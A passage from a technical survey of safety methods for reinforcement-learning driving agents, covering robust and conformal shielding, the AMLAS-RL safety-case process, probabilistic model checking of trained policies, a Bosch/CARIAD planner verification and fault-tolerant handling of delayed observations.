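In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability in the model with a confidence interval, which they calculate by sampling every action in every state. They then base the shield on the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals.

Suppose Front makes no emergency stop in 1,000 sampled seconds. A shield based on the observed frequency would set the probability of a stop to zero and let Ego follow too closely. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to 0.37 per cent, and a robust shield would use the upper limit. When a model has many intervals, each one needs a higher confidence level so that all of them are likely to be correct. With 10,000 intervals and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the upper limit rises to 1.3 per cent.

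For each state, the shield uses an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible. The smallest such bound satisfies

β(s) = min over a of [max over p of Σ p(s′) · β(s′)]

The agent picks the action a that minimizes the risk, while an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities p that maximize it. In unsafe states, β is 1.

The shield also keeps a risk budget, which prevents small risks from adding up over a drive. In the four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, taking the risky action once uses the entire budget of 0.1, so the shield permits only harmless actions afterwards. A shield like the one for Bouton's junction does not track the risk already taken, so it would permit the risky action again.

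Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on media streaming, a grid puzzle and versions of Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields based on observed frequencies often broke the safety limit with few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met it in the tests, but the agents earned lower rewards when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the ranges narrowed and the rewards approached those under a shield with known probabilities.

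The amount of data needed could be a serious obstacle in driving. Bouton's model for two cars has about 162,000 combinations of states, with four possible actions in each. Trying each action a thousand times in each combination would require 647 million simulated steps. At one step per second, that is more than 20 years of driving, and ordinary traffic would rarely produce some of the combinations.

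Sampling also cannot prove that an event is impossible. The engineer must specify which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for each one. If that minimum is 1 per cent but emergency stops happen once in 1,000 seconds, the shield may wrongly treat them as impossible.

Robust shielding can account for a wrong sensing period if the samples come from the real car, because they then include the effects of its actual readings. Samples from a simulator with the same wrong period would only reduce the shield's estimated uncertainty around the wrong probabilities.

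### Conformal shielding for unreliable perception

Even with perfect knowledge of the traffic, a shield can fail if the car misjudges its current state. The method of Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore replaces the single estimate from a perception system with a set of possible states. The shield permits an action only if it would be permitted in every state in the set:

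permitted(S) = the actions permitted in all s ∈ S

The engineer sets the size of the set using a statistical method called conformal prediction. She or he measures the network's errors on labelled images that were not used in training, then makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

If a camera's distance estimates are within 5 metres of the true gap on 95 per cent of such images, the shield treats an estimate of 38 metres as a range from 33 to 43. Ego needs a gap of more than 35 metres to hold its speed when it decides once a second, so the shield makes it brake in case the gap is only 33 metres. Ego can hold its speed only when the estimate is above 40 metres. The shield requires these extra 5 metres even when the camera's estimate is exact.

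Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which an aircraft must follow a taxiway's centre line. A small robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft, and the network had to recognise 15 combinations of position and heading. Compared with an ordinary shield, the conformal shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within 30 steps.

However, the agent sometimes got stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95 per cent this was rare, and the agent completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, the sets were larger and the agent got stuck so often that it completed fewer. The lower failure rates at these settings are partly misleading, because a run ended when the agent got stuck and so could not end in failure later.

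A 95 per cent guarantee for each image is also weaker over a whole drive. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 sets misses the true state is 79 per cent. Not every miss leads to a failure, but the risk grows with the length of the drive. The guarantee also requires the test images to resemble those the shielded agent will see. Scarbro and colleagues photographed the taxiway from random positions, whereas a shielded agent visits some positions more often than others. They leave a proof for that case to future work.

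They do prove a bound on the total risk when perception is perfect. If each action has a risk of at most λ and the agent never gets stuck, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, the bound for 30 steps is 96 per cent. The actual risk may be much lower, but a bound this high offers no useful assurance for a drive of that length.

Conformal prediction could also help with late sensor readings if the engineer compares each image with the car's state when the action takes effect, rather than when the camera took the picture. The measured errors would then include the delay, and the shield would require a larger gap.

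Larger sets also make the car more likely to get stuck. An aircraft on a quiet taxiway can stop and wait for help, but a car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, so the designer has to include the fallback action in the safety analysis.

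## Where the checks fit in developing and approving a driving system

A shield or a successful query is evidence about a model. Before a learned driving function goes on the road, its developers have to combine such evidence with test results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building this argument. AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for components that learn from labelled examples.

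AMLAS-RL has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If the component misses a requirement at a later stage, the developers return to an earlier one. The method does not include Gu's checks, but the last column of the table below shows where they could fit.

| Stage | What it produces | What a pre-training check can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Proof that the vehicle cannot meet a requirement |
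| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements precise enough for training and testing | Formulas that expose vague wording |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | Sensing and decision periods, and difficult starting positions |
| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, test results and a log of design choices | A shield and a checked reward function |
| 5. Model verification | Results from an independent team | A model in which to check the finished policy |
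| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of faulty behaviour | A list of assumptions to monitor on the road |

At the first stage, a check can keep developers from working on an impossible task. If the requirements let a car follow 10 metres behind another that may brake hard, Qd fails, and the developers can change the requirement before training.

The third stage differs most from the original AMLAS. A component that learns from labelled examples needs a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so this stage produces plans instead of a dataset. The training plan has to make the agent revisit important states often enough. A shield computed in advance can help by identifying states with only one safe action. Random starting positions rarely lead to these states, so the plan can start some episodes in them.

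Imrie and colleagues introduce formal models at the fifth stage, after training. They also argue that building such a model makes developers explore the problem, which is a good reason to build it sooner.

### A delivery vehicle that passed its first tests

The worked example in AMLAS-RL is a small simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random, and its energy lasts 250 time steps. The first stage produced three requirements:

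- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60 per cent.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 10 per cent.

The development team trained the agent and tested it 1,000 times. The agent met the requirements, so the team passed it to independent verifiers, whose plan the developers had not seen. The verifiers ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 runs to build a Markov chain, which they analysed with the model checker PRISM. A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices.

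| | Internal tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle missed the first two requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans. This is how the process should work, but the conclusions are firmer than the results justify. In the 250 trials, 144 vehicles reached the goal, and the shortfall of six from the required 150 could easily be due to chance. The pass in the random trials is just as uncertain, since 304 arrivals out of 500 are compatible with a true rate from 56 to 65 per cent.

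The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results are averaged over missions. For example, three missions with 5 steps in unsafe zones and one with 47 average 15.5 steps, even though the mission with 47 far exceeds the limit.

The table also leaves out the most common failure, running out of energy. About 32 per cent of missions in the internal tests must have ended this way, because the vehicle neither arrived nor collided. Yet successful missions used only 89 of the 250 energy units on average. An existence check from the failed starting positions would show whether the training was at fault or the goal was out of reach, in which case more training cannot help.

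### Checking the finished policy

The verifiers built their chain by counting what happened in simulated runs. With a Markov decision process of the environment, an engineer can calculate the chain instead. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state and add only the states that the policy can reach. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

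P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · Pr(s′ | s, a)

where the sum is over the actions a, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a, and Pr(s′ | s, a) comes from the model. In their example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, and to D with 0.42. Once the chain is complete, the model checker Storm computes the probability of events such as an eventual collision.

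The method needs only the network's output in each state, so it works for networks of any size. But the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must depend only on the current state. A model with many states can also be slow to check; one with 15,625 states took 22 minutes.

Many agents choose actions at random according to their policy during training, then always take the most probable action after training. Gross and Spieker show why a check must assume the same way of choosing actions that the agent will use in operation. Their agent for the video game Crazy Climber had a collision probability of 0 when it always took the most probable action and 1 when it chose at random according to its policy.

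Their results also show how a check before training differs from one afterwards. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the trained policy succeeded with a probability of 0.7. Checking the same model without the policy took 0.06 seconds and gave a probability of 1.0, presumably the best that any policy could achieve. A check before training would have shown that the task was solvable, but only the later check showed that this agent had not solved it.

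The chain for the delivery vehicle contains less information. Its states record whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, at the goal or in a collision, along with the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The energy falls by one at every step, so each state can occur at only one step of the mission. If the verifiers kept the energy at full resolution, the chain reproduces the frequencies in the 5,000 runs exactly, and counting arrivals would have given the same 60.4 per cent as PRISM.

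The formulas need checking too. As printed, the definitions use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for an arrival, but the PRISM properties swap them. Taken literally, the properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results suggest that the verifiers ran the correct version.

Without a shield, Gu and colleagues needed repeated rounds of training and checking because a failed check rejects a policy but doesn't repair it. Training for more episodes makes the agent more likely to meet the situation in which it failed, but doesn't guarantee it. The total amount of training depends on how the engineer increases the number of episodes from round to round. Ten rounds that rise from 100 to 1,000 episodes in steps of 100 take 5,500 episodes in total. If the number doubles each round instead, the total is less than twice the number in the final round.

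This loop may never end if the scene has no safe route to the goal, which a pre-training check can rule out. A shield removes the need to repeat the safety check, because the agent can learn only from safe actions. The agent may still fail to reach the goal, so the engineer has to check that separately.

### A highway planner at Bosch and CARIAD

Model checking can also run alongside development, as it did for a highway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD were building for production cars. König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked successive versions of the planner and described the work in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024). The planner was hand-written in C++, and the part they checked, more than 1,000 lines long, decided when to move to a faster lane.

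A program translated the code into a model for nuXmv and connected it to a model of a three-lane highway. Every second, each of the other cars could choose an acceleration between −8 and 6 metres per second squared and could start or abandon a lane change. The highway model excluded traffic that would make a crash unavoidable, so the ego vehicle could always escape by staying in its lane and braking immediately. Because König and colleagues proved this property separately, they could attribute a collision with a car ahead to the planner.

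The search found two serious errors. In the first, the planner considered only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car moved out of the lane and sped up, the ego vehicle accelerated too and hit a car further ahead that was braking hard. Tracking two cars, or any fixed number, would not solve the problem, because all of them could change lane and reveal a stationary car beyond them. The ego vehicle needs enough distance to stop in that case too.

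The second error occurred because the planner looked only at neighbouring lanes. It decided to move into the middle lane, signalled for two seconds and then changed lane. Meanwhile, another car entered the middle lane from the far side, and the two collided. König and colleagues reproduced both crashes in a simulator with the complete driving software. They concede that ordinary testing could have found these errors, though with much more effort.

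A bounded search, which covers runs up to a fixed length and can find errors but not prove there are none, took about a minute with one or two other cars and 20 minutes with ten. An unbounded search, which can do both, took 30 seconds with one other car, between one and seven hours with two, and 5.7 days with four. These times exclude searches that the team gave up on, some after weeks. All the timed searches ended with a counterexample, so they do not show how long it would take to prove the real planner safe.

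The team considered two minutes acceptable for a check run on every code change, four hours for a nightly check and five days for a release check. Developers without model-checking experience could handle routine updates, which meant adding comments that linked the planner's variables to the highway model, but they needed an expert's help with larger changes. nuXmv kept returning essentially the same counterexample until someone fixed the error. To find both errors in one version, the team had to forbid the ego vehicle from changing lanes in one of the searches.

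König and colleagues write that they cannot apply their tools directly to most learned planners. The tools could in principle translate a neural network written in C++, but the search would take too long and suffer from numerical instability. Prebet and colleagues used specialised tools to search small networks, but the highway model is easier to reuse because its description of the traffic doesn't depend on who or what wrote the planner.

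Both errors came from the information that the planner received, so an agent trained on the same inputs would miss the same things. Qd would not reveal this problem, since UPPAAL computes a shield from the full state of the model, including cars that the agent cannot see. An engineer could instead group the states that produce identical inputs and keep only the actions that the shield permits in every state of a group. If no action remains for a group that the agent can reach, the inputs are insufficient for an agent without memory, and the engineer has to add information or increase the required distance before training.

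### When an observation arrives late

An engineer who fixes the sensing and decision periods before training assumes that every reading and calculation will finish on time. On a real car, a slow sensor, a congested network or a busy processor can delay them. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, measured the effects of such delays in highway-env. They trained an agent in the ordinary simulator, where the traffic waits for the agent's decision, and then let the traffic keep moving while the agent computed.

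With observations delayed by a fixed 0.1 seconds, the probability of leaving the lane stayed at 0.01 per cent. It rose to 23 per cent at 0.2 seconds and 54 per cent at 0.3 seconds. The policy was the same in each case, so a check that assumed observations arrived without delay would have given the same result every time.

Su and colleagues added a switch between the agent and simpler controllers that follow fixed rules. They modelled it as a timed automaton that works as follows:

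1. The switch selects a time limit and a backup controller, and starts a clock.
2. If an observation arrives within the limit, the learned agent chooses the action.
3. If the limit passes first, the backup controller takes over and chooses an action once the observation arrives.
4. Control then returns to the agent or stays with the backup for further decisions, depending on conditions such as the state of the road.

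The backup controller also has to wait for the late observation, so the switch changes how the car responds to a delay but does not shorten it. The switch, as described, sets no limit on this wait. If a sensor stopped working completely, the car would need another fallback that requires no new observation.

Su and colleagues tried limits of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds with each of two backup controllers, giving four configurations. To compare them, they converted the timed automaton into a Markov decision process. They left the configuration as a choice for the designer and assigned probabilities to events outside the designer's control, such as a late observation. They took these probabilities from simulations and from an assumed distribution of delays, roughly exponential with an average of 0.2 seconds. Under that distribution, 61 per cent of observations arrive after 0.1 seconds and 37 per cent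 after 0.2, so the backup controllers would be used often.

A new model checker, MOPMC, then searched for the best mix of configurations. The designer sets limits on several measures at once, here the cost of using the backup controllers, the time to collision, the headway (the time gap to the car in front) and the probability of leaving the lane. If no mix meets all the limits, MOPMC can find the one with the smallest average squared deviation from them. Su and colleagues tested the resulting mix in the simulator and compared it with the agent alone. The table shows the median headway and the time to collision that 10 per cent of measurements fall below.

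| Average delay | Controller | Time to collision (s) | Headway (s) | Probability of leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Agent alone | 17.6 | 3.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 s | With switch | 17.3 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 s | Agent alone | 14.5 | 4.0 | 11.5% |
| 0.2 s | With switch | 23.7 | 5.9 | 17.2% |
| 0.3 s | Agent alone | 12.7 | 4.3 | 28.5% |
| 0.3 s | With switch | 37.7 | 7.8 | 35.7% |

The switch kept the car much further from the traffic ahead at the longer delays, but the car left its lane more often at every delay. At an average delay of 0.1 seconds, it left its lane more than six times as often, and time to collision did not improve. Su and colleagues explain that their backup controllers react only to headway and time to collision. They had listed lane keeping as a requirement the backup controllers should protect, so the design failed by that standard.

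The analysis could have shown this before the simulations. For an average delay of 0.2 seconds, the lowest probability of leaving the lane in any mix of the four configurations was 16.4 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the agent alone. Never switching was not among the options, so MOPMC could not select it. Its predictions for the chosen mix were accurate, with a 17.2 per cent probability of leaving the lane in both the model and the simulator. However, many of the model's probabilities came from the same simulator, which makes the match weaker evidence of the model's accuracy.

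A timed game can help to set the time limit before training if the environment is allowed to delay the controller's decisions. In the car-following example, a delay of at most L seconds adds to the decision period D, so Ego can hold its speed only if

gap ≥ 15 + 20(D + L)

At a gap of 30 metres and a decision period of half a second, an observation can be delayed by at most 0.25 seconds. Under the delay distribution that Su and colleagues assumed, 29 per cent of observations would be later than that. The engineer would then need a larger gap, faster hardware or a fallback that brakes if an observation has not arrived within 0.25 seconds.

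### Hazards outside every stage

The pre-training check, the training, the trials and the check of the finished policy could all succeed without showing how the car would react to a driver heading the wrong way down a highway. In Gu's templates, other vehicles follow the trajectories in the scene file, and König's highway model has traffic in one direction only. An agent trained in highway-env's ordinary highway task never meets a wrong-way driver either.

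ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls for developers to minimise unsafe scenarios, including unknown ones. A model checker can find an unexpected combination of the events in its model, as it did at Bosch and CARIAD, but it cannot find kinds of events that the model leaves out. The highway model used there assumed perfect sensors, perfect control of the car and one-second time steps. König and colleagues say it is unclear what a proof in that model would mean for the real system.

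Requirements can be incomplete too. AMLAS-RL assumes that the safety requirements it receives from the wider system are correct, so the later stages may never test for a hazard that the first analysis missed. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It could satisfy all three of its requirements and still endanger its load.

At the sixth stage, the developers log faulty behaviour, including the sequence of states that led to it. They could also compare the traffic with the assumptions of the pre-training model. If that model limits braking to 8 metres per second squared and a car ahead brakes at 9, the log should include the event even if no crash follows, because the shield's guarantee did not cover braking that hard. The developers could then correct the model and compute a new shield before the same event causes a crash. This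 works only for events that the sensors register. If the camera never detects a pedestrian, the developers have no record of the pedestrian to compare with the model.
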